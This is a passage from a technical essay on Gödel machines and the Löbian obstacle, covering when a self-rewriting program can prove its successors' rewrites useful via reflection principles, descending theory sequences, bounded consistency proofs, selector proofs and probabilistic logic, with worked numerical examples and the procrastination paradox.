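Suppose the machine lives for 1,000 steps and its present software earns 1 unit per step. Starting at step 101, the old searcher takes 500 steps to find and install a program X, while a searcher twice as fast takes 250. The table leaves out the time it takes to install the faster searcher.

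| Reward from X | Total at the old speed | Total at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units per step | 500 + 1,200 = 1,700 | 250 + 1,950 = 2,200 |
| Nothing | 500 | 250 |

Engineers who believe that A is sound can rule out the second case, because soundness makes the target theorem for X true, and a true target theorem would not allow such a loss. The machine can rule it out only by proving that the target theorem its searcher will accept is true. If that theorem can't be identified in advance, the machine needs a reflection principle for target theorems. The fact that both verifiers accept exactly the same proofs does not help, since this is true in both rows.

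"The same proofs, but faster" is also ambiguous for this machine, because each target theorem specifies the time of the switch. If the searcher finds a proof about step 601 at step 350, check() waits until step 601 before it starts X. To switch sooner, the machine needs a different proof, about an earlier time. Schmidhuber notes that a proof technique may yield different proofs when it starts at different times, so a faster searcher may well find one. But even if A is sound, the usefulness of X at step 601 doesn't imply that X is useful at step 351.

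The speed-up can be proved without self-trust if later rewrites keep their old timing and the saved time goes to the problem solver. Suppose the machine works in rounds of 100 steps. It clears the searcher's storage for 40 steps, runs the solver for 20, and then runs proof techniques for 40. Each solver step adds 1 unit of utility, and a later program can take over only at the end of a round. The proposed rewrite doubles the speed of the clearing routine and gives the 20 steps it saves to the solver. Installing the new routine takes 10 steps of the first round.

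The proof techniques then run at the same steps as before. In the first round, the solver gets 30 steps instead of 20, and in every later round it gets 40 instead of 20. If X takes over after five rounds, the machine has gained 10 + 4 × 20 = 90 units, whatever X does afterwards. If no later program takes over, the gain keeps growing. The machine can therefore prove (2) without any premise about the quality of X.

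As in the previous example, the proof techniques must not read anything that the change affects, and the solver's extra work must not reduce what X can earn. The proof also needs the premise that more time for the solver means more reward. For a solver that only delivers electric shocks, this premise is false, and so is (2). Even when all the conditions hold, the rewrite helps only the solver. The machine does not find its next rewrite any sooner, though finding rewrites sooner was the main reason for wanting a faster searcher.

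### Different proofs and stronger axioms

Changing the search order can change which proof a searcher finds and accepts first, even if its verifier stays the same. Suppose the old order leads to program X and the new order to program Y, each with a valid target theorem. Even if A is sound, these theorems show only that X and Y were each better than waiting at the time of the switch. They do not show which program is better, so the machine needs more than self-trust to prove that the new order is an improvement.

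The initial software needs no proof, so designers can avoid this problem by building a useful order into it. Schmidhuber describes an initial searcher that keeps the techniques that proved earlier target theorems. It spends half its time on techniques that begin with the latest successful one and the other half on new ones. This works only if earlier rewrites have left the searcher in place.

A new verifier may also accept proofs that the old one would reject. The easy case is a verifier that accepts theorems of A as additional axioms, which Schmidhuber suggests to speed things up. A can prove that each shortened proof can be expanded into a full one, so Goertzel's condition holds. The set of theorems stays the same, but the searcher finds some of them sooner, so proving that the change is useful involves the same difficulties as for any faster searcher. Here, too, the designers can make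 the change at the start. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which generally useful theorems they should add to A as axioms.

The machine can't use this method to justify an axiom that makes A stronger. Suppose the new verifier uses A + Con(A). Goertzel's condition holds for the new axiom itself, because if Con(A) is false, A is inconsistent and the old verifier accepts every statement. But the machine must prove the condition for every statement, including "0 = 1". It would have to prove that if A + Con(A) proves 0 = 1, A does too, which means that if A is consistent, so is A + Con(A). If A proved this, A + Con(A) could prove its own consistency, which is impossible if A + Con(A) is consistent.

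Yudkowsky's test for an isolated verifier rejects stronger axioms because the old verifier would not accept the new proofs. Intuitionistic mathematics drops the rule that every statement is either true or false, but its proofs are also valid classically, so the test would allow the machine to switch to it from classical mathematics. It would not allow the machine to switch back. Yudkowsky found the proposal unsatisfying because of restrictions like this, and was more interested in an AI that could weigh the merits of the two kinds of mathematics.

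Goertzel accepted that a machine of this kind misses improvements it can't prove from its built-in axioms, and he saw this as a limitation of AI based on theorem proving. He thought a system that tolerates contradictions could get past its initial axioms by chance or through contact with the world, though he saw obvious risks in this. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI should not infer everything from a single contradiction, but he thought a contradiction always indicates a mistake. An inconsistent system can prove more statements, but he saw no benefit in this unless it tends to prove the true and useful ones.

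Paul Fidika quoted Yudkowsky's remark about superior verifiers and argued that dividing the machine into separate parts could not solve the problem. He considered the task of printing the first string of n bits that no program shorter than n bits can print. If the machine and the task together take fewer than n bits to describe, the machine cannot succeed, because together they would be a shorter program that prints the string. For a large enough n, the machine also can't reliably recognise a program that would succeed. Otherwise a short program could print the string by offering the machine every candidate in turn and running the first one it accepts. Fidika concluded that a self-improving AI sometimes has to rely on its environment to select changes for it. Few utility functions would reward this task, but the argument also applies to new axioms, because the machine cannot reliably identify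 all the true ones by reasoning from those it has.

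## Whether other theories or restricted utility functions restore self-trust

Löb's theorem prevents a theory from proving its own reflection principle, but a successor doesn't have to use the same theory as the machine that installs it. The machine may need to trust its successor's proofs only for certain statements or up to a certain length. One theory is usually said to trust another if it proves that whatever the other proves is true.

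### Seven rewrites from the seventh theory

In the simplest proposal, each successor uses a weaker theory than its predecessor. Fallenstein and Soares take this idea from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. They let T0 be ZFC. T1 adds the reflection principle for T0 as an axiom scheme, T2 adds the one for T1, and so on. All these theories are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large infinite number that mathematicians usually assume exists when they want to show that ZFC is consistent.

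A machine that uses T7 can prove (8) for a successor that uses T6, so it can derive target theorem (4). That successor can approve one that uses T5. After seven such rewrites the machine uses T0, and it can't justify another rewrite by this argument. It also loses theorems as it rewrites itself. For example, T7 proves that T6 is consistent, but T6 does not prove its own consistency.

Rewrites that need no self-trust, such as giving the problem solver more time, can leave the theory unchanged, so they don't advance the countdown. Designers can also start the countdown high enough to cover every rewrite the machine could make. If a machine lives for at most 10,000 steps and every rewrite takes at least ten, it can't make more than 1,000 rewrites, so starting at T1000 is enough. If designers can't limit the machine's lifetime, no starting number is sure to be high enough. Combining all the theories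 into one doesn't help, because the combined theory justifies trust in each theory on the list but not in itself. The first successor would have to use one theory from the list, such as T5000, and the countdown would start from there.

### A sequence that does not run out

An agent could rewrite itself any number of times if each theory in an endless sequence trusted the next. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft contains such a sequence, in which each theory has the reflection principle for its successor as an axiom scheme. In *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Stiennon reports a proof that exactly one sequence fits this definition, although it looks circular because each theory refers to one that is not yet defined.

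The theories in a well-defined sequence can still be inconsistent. Suppose every theory in a sequence contains Peano arithmetic (PA), and PA proves, as a single statement, that each theory proves the next one consistent. Let P be the statement that all the theories are inconsistent.

1. If PA proves P, then so does every theory in the sequence. Each theory then proves that the next one is inconsistent as well as consistent, so all of them are inconsistent and P is true.
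2. PA can carry out this reasoning, so PA proves "if Prov(P), then P".
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
4. The first theory therefore proves that the second is both inconsistent and consistent, so the first theory is inconsistent.

Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, avoids this with a condition that PA can check for each number but not for all numbers together. The note describes work with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Its theories, here written U0, U1, U2 and so on, each consist of PA and one further axiom. The axiom of Un is:

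if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then Un+1 is consistent

For any particular n, PA can decode the number and confirm that it is not a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. U5000 therefore proves that U5001 is consistent. But PA cannot prove that no n codes such a proof, because that statement is Con(ZFC). The Löbian argument therefore lacks the premise its first step needs.

Fallenstein shows that these theories are consistent if ZFC is. Suppose ZFC were inconsistent. Then some smallest number n would code a contradiction, the condition in Un would fail, and Un would be no stronger than PA. The theory before it would amount to PA + Con(PA), and there would be only finitely many theories back to U0, each of which ZFC proves consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, U0 is consistent. If U0 were inconsistent, ZFC would prove that too, and would therefore prove its own consistency,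 which by Gödel's second theorem only an inconsistent ZFC can do. The later theories are also consistent, because an inconsistent Un+1 would make Un inconsistent. Every added axiom is therefore true, so the theories are sound as well.

Un trusts Un+1 only for universal statements. Un proves that Un+1 is consistent, which rules out false universal theorems. Each successor still loses some theorems, since Un+1 can't prove its own consistency. But from some point on, all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength, so the losses don't accumulate as they do between T7 and T0.

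### Writing utility as a universal statement

This kind of trust is useful only if the theorems the successor acts on are universal statements. A goal such as never destroying the world can be stated this way if the world is computable, because one can then check for each time t whether the world still exists at t. A comparison of two expected utilities over an endless life is not obviously of this form.

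Fallenstein and Soares obtain the right form by discounting. Let a0, a1, a2 and so on be the expected rewards at each step after a proposed action, and f0, f1, f2 and so on those after the fallback action. All of them lie between 0 and 1, and a program can compute them exactly as fractions. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the target theorem is:

a0 + a1/2 + a2/4 + … ≥ f0 + f1/2 + f2/4 + …  (10)

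Nobody can check this by adding up infinitely many terms. But the steps after step N have a total weight of only 1/2^N. Let A(N) and F(N) be the two sums up to and including step N. Then (10) is equivalent to:

for all N, A(N) + 1/2^N ≥ F(N)  (11)

The left side of (11) is the most the action could still be worth, given its first rewards. If (10) is true, this is never below F(N). Conversely, if (11) holds for every N, then (10) follows, because 1/2^N goes to zero as N grows. Fallenstein and Soares use separate cut-off points for the two sums, but one is enough here. For each N, (11) is a finite calculation with fractions, so the statement that (11) holds for every N is universal.

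Suppose a rewrite yields no reward at step 0 and 1 unit at every later step, while the fallback yields 1 unit at step 0 and nothing afterwards. Both sums equal 1, and (11) holds with equality for every N. If the new software missed its reward at step 10, (11) would still hold up to N = 9 but fail at N = 10.

The action is strictly better than the fallback when A(N) is greater than F(N) + 1/2^N for some N. This claim is existential rather than universal, so a consistent theory may prove it even when it is false. Designers can avoid this problem by requiring a margin, for instance that the action be better by at least 0.01, because the margin can be added to F(N) in (11). The machine would then reject an improvement of 0.005, unless the margin can be chosen separately for each proof. Without a margin, the method suits Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem (3) better than (2).

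| Claim | Form | Does Un trust Un+1 for it? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine never sends a forbidden output. | Universal | Yes |
| A rewrite is at least as good, with computable discounted rewards. | Universal, by (11) | Yes |
| A rewrite is strictly better, with the same rewards. | Some N exists | Only with a stated margin |
| A rewrite is strictly better over a life with a known last step, in a fully computable environment. | Finite calculation | Yes |
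| A certain button will eventually be pressed. | Some time exists | No |

The fourth case needs no discounting, so it allows equation (1) as Schmidhuber wrote it. Both cases about better rewrites require computability. Under Solomonoff's prior, for example, no program can compute the expected rewards exactly, so a calculation can no longer check (11) for each N.

### Why the default branch is still a problem

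Fallenstein and Soares state that an agent with this utility can approve an indefinite series of successors, but omit the full proof for lack of space. They could not extend the method to Gödel machines. On the default branch, a Gödel machine that uses Un keeps accepting proofs in Un. It can prove that Un+1 is consistent, but not that Un is, so it still can't rule out that its old software will use a contradiction to install an excellent program.

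Designers could change the machine so that its verifier moves to the next theory at a fixed time whether or not the machine switches. After that time, both branches would use a theory that the present machine trusts, which removes the lucky contradiction. But this does not provide a proof of (3). As in the earlier comparison of two slightly different searchers, trust in later rewrites gives only a lower limit on each branch's utility, and the proof also requires an upper limit on the default branch's utility.

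### The procrastination paradox

Too much self-trust can also make an agent fail. In Fallenstein and Soares's example, an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, in which case it faces the same choice again with the same code. The agent reasons that if it does not press now, then at the next step it will either press or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. If it trusts such proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it can wait. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

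An agent whose theory contained (8) for itself could turn this into a formal proof. An agent that uses ZFC can't, so it presses if that is its fallback action. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

The paradox also explains why Fallenstein's sequence can't be extended to all statements. The problem appears in an endless series of agents, where agent n presses the button unless its theory proves that a later agent will. (No real agent could establish that a proof doesn't exist, but theories can describe such agents.) If each theory trusts the next for every statement, agent n's theory proves that some later agent will press, because agent n + 1 either presses or has a proof, which agent n's theory trusts, that someone after it will. So no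 agent presses, and every theory has proved something false. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's endless sequence with full trust was unsound, though they had found a consistent version.

The false claim has the form "there is an agent such that no number codes a certain proof". Roughly, a theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false statements of this form. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from the theorem that no program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories, each proving the next 2-consistent. Designers who want an endless series of successors with sound theories must therefore accept limited trust.

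A commenter on the forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traces the paradox to a chain of reasoning with no base case. If the chain of successors has to end, the button gets pressed. For example, in the countdown from T7, the agent can wait at most seven steps, because an agent that uses T0 cannot trust any successor.

Discounting also removes the paradox in an endless chain. If pressing at once is worth 1 unit and each step of delay halves this, waiting is worth at most half a unit. The claim that waiting is at least as good fails (11) at N = 2, where the left side is at most 3/4 and the right side is 1. Another commenter thought such a utility function might be the right one but had doubts, asking whether a flourishing civilisation that eventually dies could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. With a discount of one half,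 everything after step 20 has a total weight of about a millionth of a unit, so the machine would give it all up for two millionths of a unit now. A slower discount delays this but doesn't prevent it.

### Trusting only short proofs

A machine with a limited lifetime can find only proofs of limited length, so it needs much less than Con(A). Let Con(A, n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols derives a contradiction from A. If A is consistent, it proves every such statement, since a proof can go through all the candidates one by one. But this quickly becomes impractical, because two symbols already form about 10^30 strings of length 100.

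Much shorter proofs exist. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews the known bounds on the length of a theory's proof that none of its own proofs of length n or less reaches a contradiction. Harvey Friedman showed that the length is at least n^ε for some ε above 0. Pudlák found an upper bound polynomial in n for theories including PA and the usual axioms of set theory. For theories with finitely many axioms, and a proof system that lets one name an object after proving that it exists, the upper bound is proportional to n and the lower bound to n/(log n)².

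The short proofs rely on partial definitions of truth. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical statements, but for each level of complexity some formula defines it up to that level. A proof of n symbols contains only statements of limited complexity, so A can prove that the axioms in it are true, that each inference preserves truth, and so that the last line is true. This conclusion is more useful to a Gödel machine than consistency, because if the last line is a target theorem, the machine obtains what (8) was meant to provide, for proofs of up to n symbols and with the same theory A in both machines.

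The machine doesn't have to search for these proofs. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) describes an algorithm that writes the proof of bounded consistency for any n in polynomial time, and designers could include a similar one among the initial proof techniques. But writing the proof uses some of the machine's remaining steps. Suppose the machine has 1,100,000 steps left and writes one symbol per step. Suppose also that it needs a proof of 10n symbols to trust proofs of up to n symbols. (The factor of 10 is invented, because the known bounds leave the constants open.) Approving a successor that accepts only proofs of up to 10,000 symbols would then take 100,000 steps. If the proof took n² symbols instead, the machine would run out of steps even with a limit of 1,050 symbols.

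With the factor of 10, a successor that accepts 10,000 symbols can approve a next one that accepts at most 1,000, and the one after that accepts at most 100. This is the same countdown as before, but in symbols instead of theories. The default branch also requires a long proof, because the old verifier is limited only by the time left. To rule out every contradiction the verifier could find in the 100,000 steps left after the proof, the machine would have to spend 1,000,000 steps writing it, which is ten elevenths of its remaining time.

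One might hope for a single short proof that covers every limit at once. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows why this fails. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose a theory proves:

for all k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k)

If the theory had a general proof of bounded trust, it would also prove p(k) for every k above some number. If p(k) states that driving off a cliff is at least as good as parking for a robot with k steps left, A would be committed to that statement for all large k. Each limit therefore needs its own proof.

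Critch applies the theorem to a game in which two programs can read each other's code. Each cooperates if it finds a proof, within its length limit, that the other will cooperate. If the limit is large enough, both find such a proof and cooperate. The conditional is true by design here, since finding the proof makes a program cooperate. Target theorems are different, because acting on a proof that a rewrite is useful does not make the rewrite useful.

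Limits on length are also unlikely to help a machine adopt stronger axioms. Pudlák conjectures that if a theory T proves that S is consistent, then S has no polynomial-length proofs of T's bounded consistency. A would then have no short proofs certifying A + Con(A), even for a machine with a short life. Proving the conjecture would also settle whether P equals NP, so nobody expects a proof soon. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) does give polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for some smaller extensions, which add a weaker kind of consistency statement. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers a sceptic who accepts only a system weaker than PA. If similar conjectures are right, any proof she accepts will exclude only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. A small, highly trusted verifier would have the same difficulty certifying a powerful one.

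### Artemov's proof of consistency

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that PA can prove its own consistency if one states consistency differently. He accepts that PA does not prove Con(PA), but he considers this formula stronger than consistency, because in PA "every number" can't be restricted to the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which are the only ones that code real proofs. He replaces the formula with an infinite list of statements: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not code one, and so on.

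A "selector proof" of such a list consists of a program s that writes a PA proof of the nth statement for each number n, and a single PA proof that s always succeeds. Artemov builds s from the same partial definitions of truth, choosing for each proof a definition that covers all its lines. Both parts are finite, and *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) points out that a program can check them. Artemov concludes that logic does not prevent AI systems from verifying their own derivations.

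That may be right for derivations the system already has, but a Gödel machine must judge its successor before the successor has found any proofs, so it needs one statement that covers all of them. A can prove "for every x, s(x) is a proof that x is harmless", but to conclude "every x is harmless" it would have to infer truth from provability, which Löb's theorem restricts. Artemov confirms that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA. A machine with a deadline could combine the statements for all proofs it has time to find, but this amounts to bounded consistency, with the same drawbacks.

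Artemov also describes a trivial selector. If a number codes a proof of 0 = 1, the selector derives the desired statement from the contradiction. For any other number, it confirms the statement by calculation. PA proves that this selector always succeeds, and the same construction works for an inconsistent theory. Artemov excludes it by requiring a sound informal argument behind the formal proof. He replies to critics that logicians already rely on such judgement when they choose Con(PA) over contrived formulas. But check() takes only formal proofs as input, so it could not distinguish a meaningful selector from a trivial one.

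The method doesn't justify much stronger axioms either. PA has no selector proof for the consistency of PA + Con(PA), although *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) gives selector proofs for the consistency of theories formed by repeatedly adding the weaker "slow" consistency statements to PA.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem is about proofs, so a machine that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements might avoid it. In a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed that an assignment of probabilities can describe itself almost exactly. If a statement's probability lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the assignment gives probability 1 to the claim that it lies there. For example, a statement that is true if and only if its own probability is below one half must have probability exactly one half,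 and the assignment remains uncertain whether that probability is slightly lower.

This doesn't give a Gödel machine any new target theorems. The draft proves that such an assignment exists, but no program can compute it. It also permits procrastination, as Fallenstein and Soares report. The forum post on reflective oracles shows how this happens in a related model, in which agents consult an oracle about the probable behaviour of programs that consult the same oracle. An agent has to press a button only when the probability that a later agent presses it is below 1. Suppose the probability of a press at step i or later were below 1. The probability of a press after step i would then also be below 1, so agent i would have to press. That would make the first probability 1, which contradicts the assumption. Every one of these probabilities must therefore be 1, so no agent has to press, and it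 is possible that none ever does.

*Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that a computer could run in principle. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it sees more proofs. In the long run, it trusts its own later probabilities. For example, even if it now gives a statement a low probability, it gives that statement at least 95% on the assumption that its later probability will exceed 95%. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), it does not expect its future beliefs to be wrong in any particular direction. This trust has limited precision, again because of statements about its own future probabilities.

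An agent of this kind could also bet on Goldbach's conjecture, and so press the green button without a proof. The result doesn't fully justify approving a successor, because it concerns the algorithm's own later beliefs, and a rewritten searcher may form its beliefs differently. Its guarantees also hold only in the long run, so they don't ensure that the algorithm is right about a particular rewrite at a particular time.

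Even without these gaps, a 95% probability that a rewrite is useful does not prove (2) or (3). To use that probability, designers would have to replace check() with a rule that compares estimated utilities, which would bring the machine closer to the agents in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's tiling results. The machine could then approve a successor that searches for proofs a little faster, but Theorem 4.1 would no longer apply to the machine.
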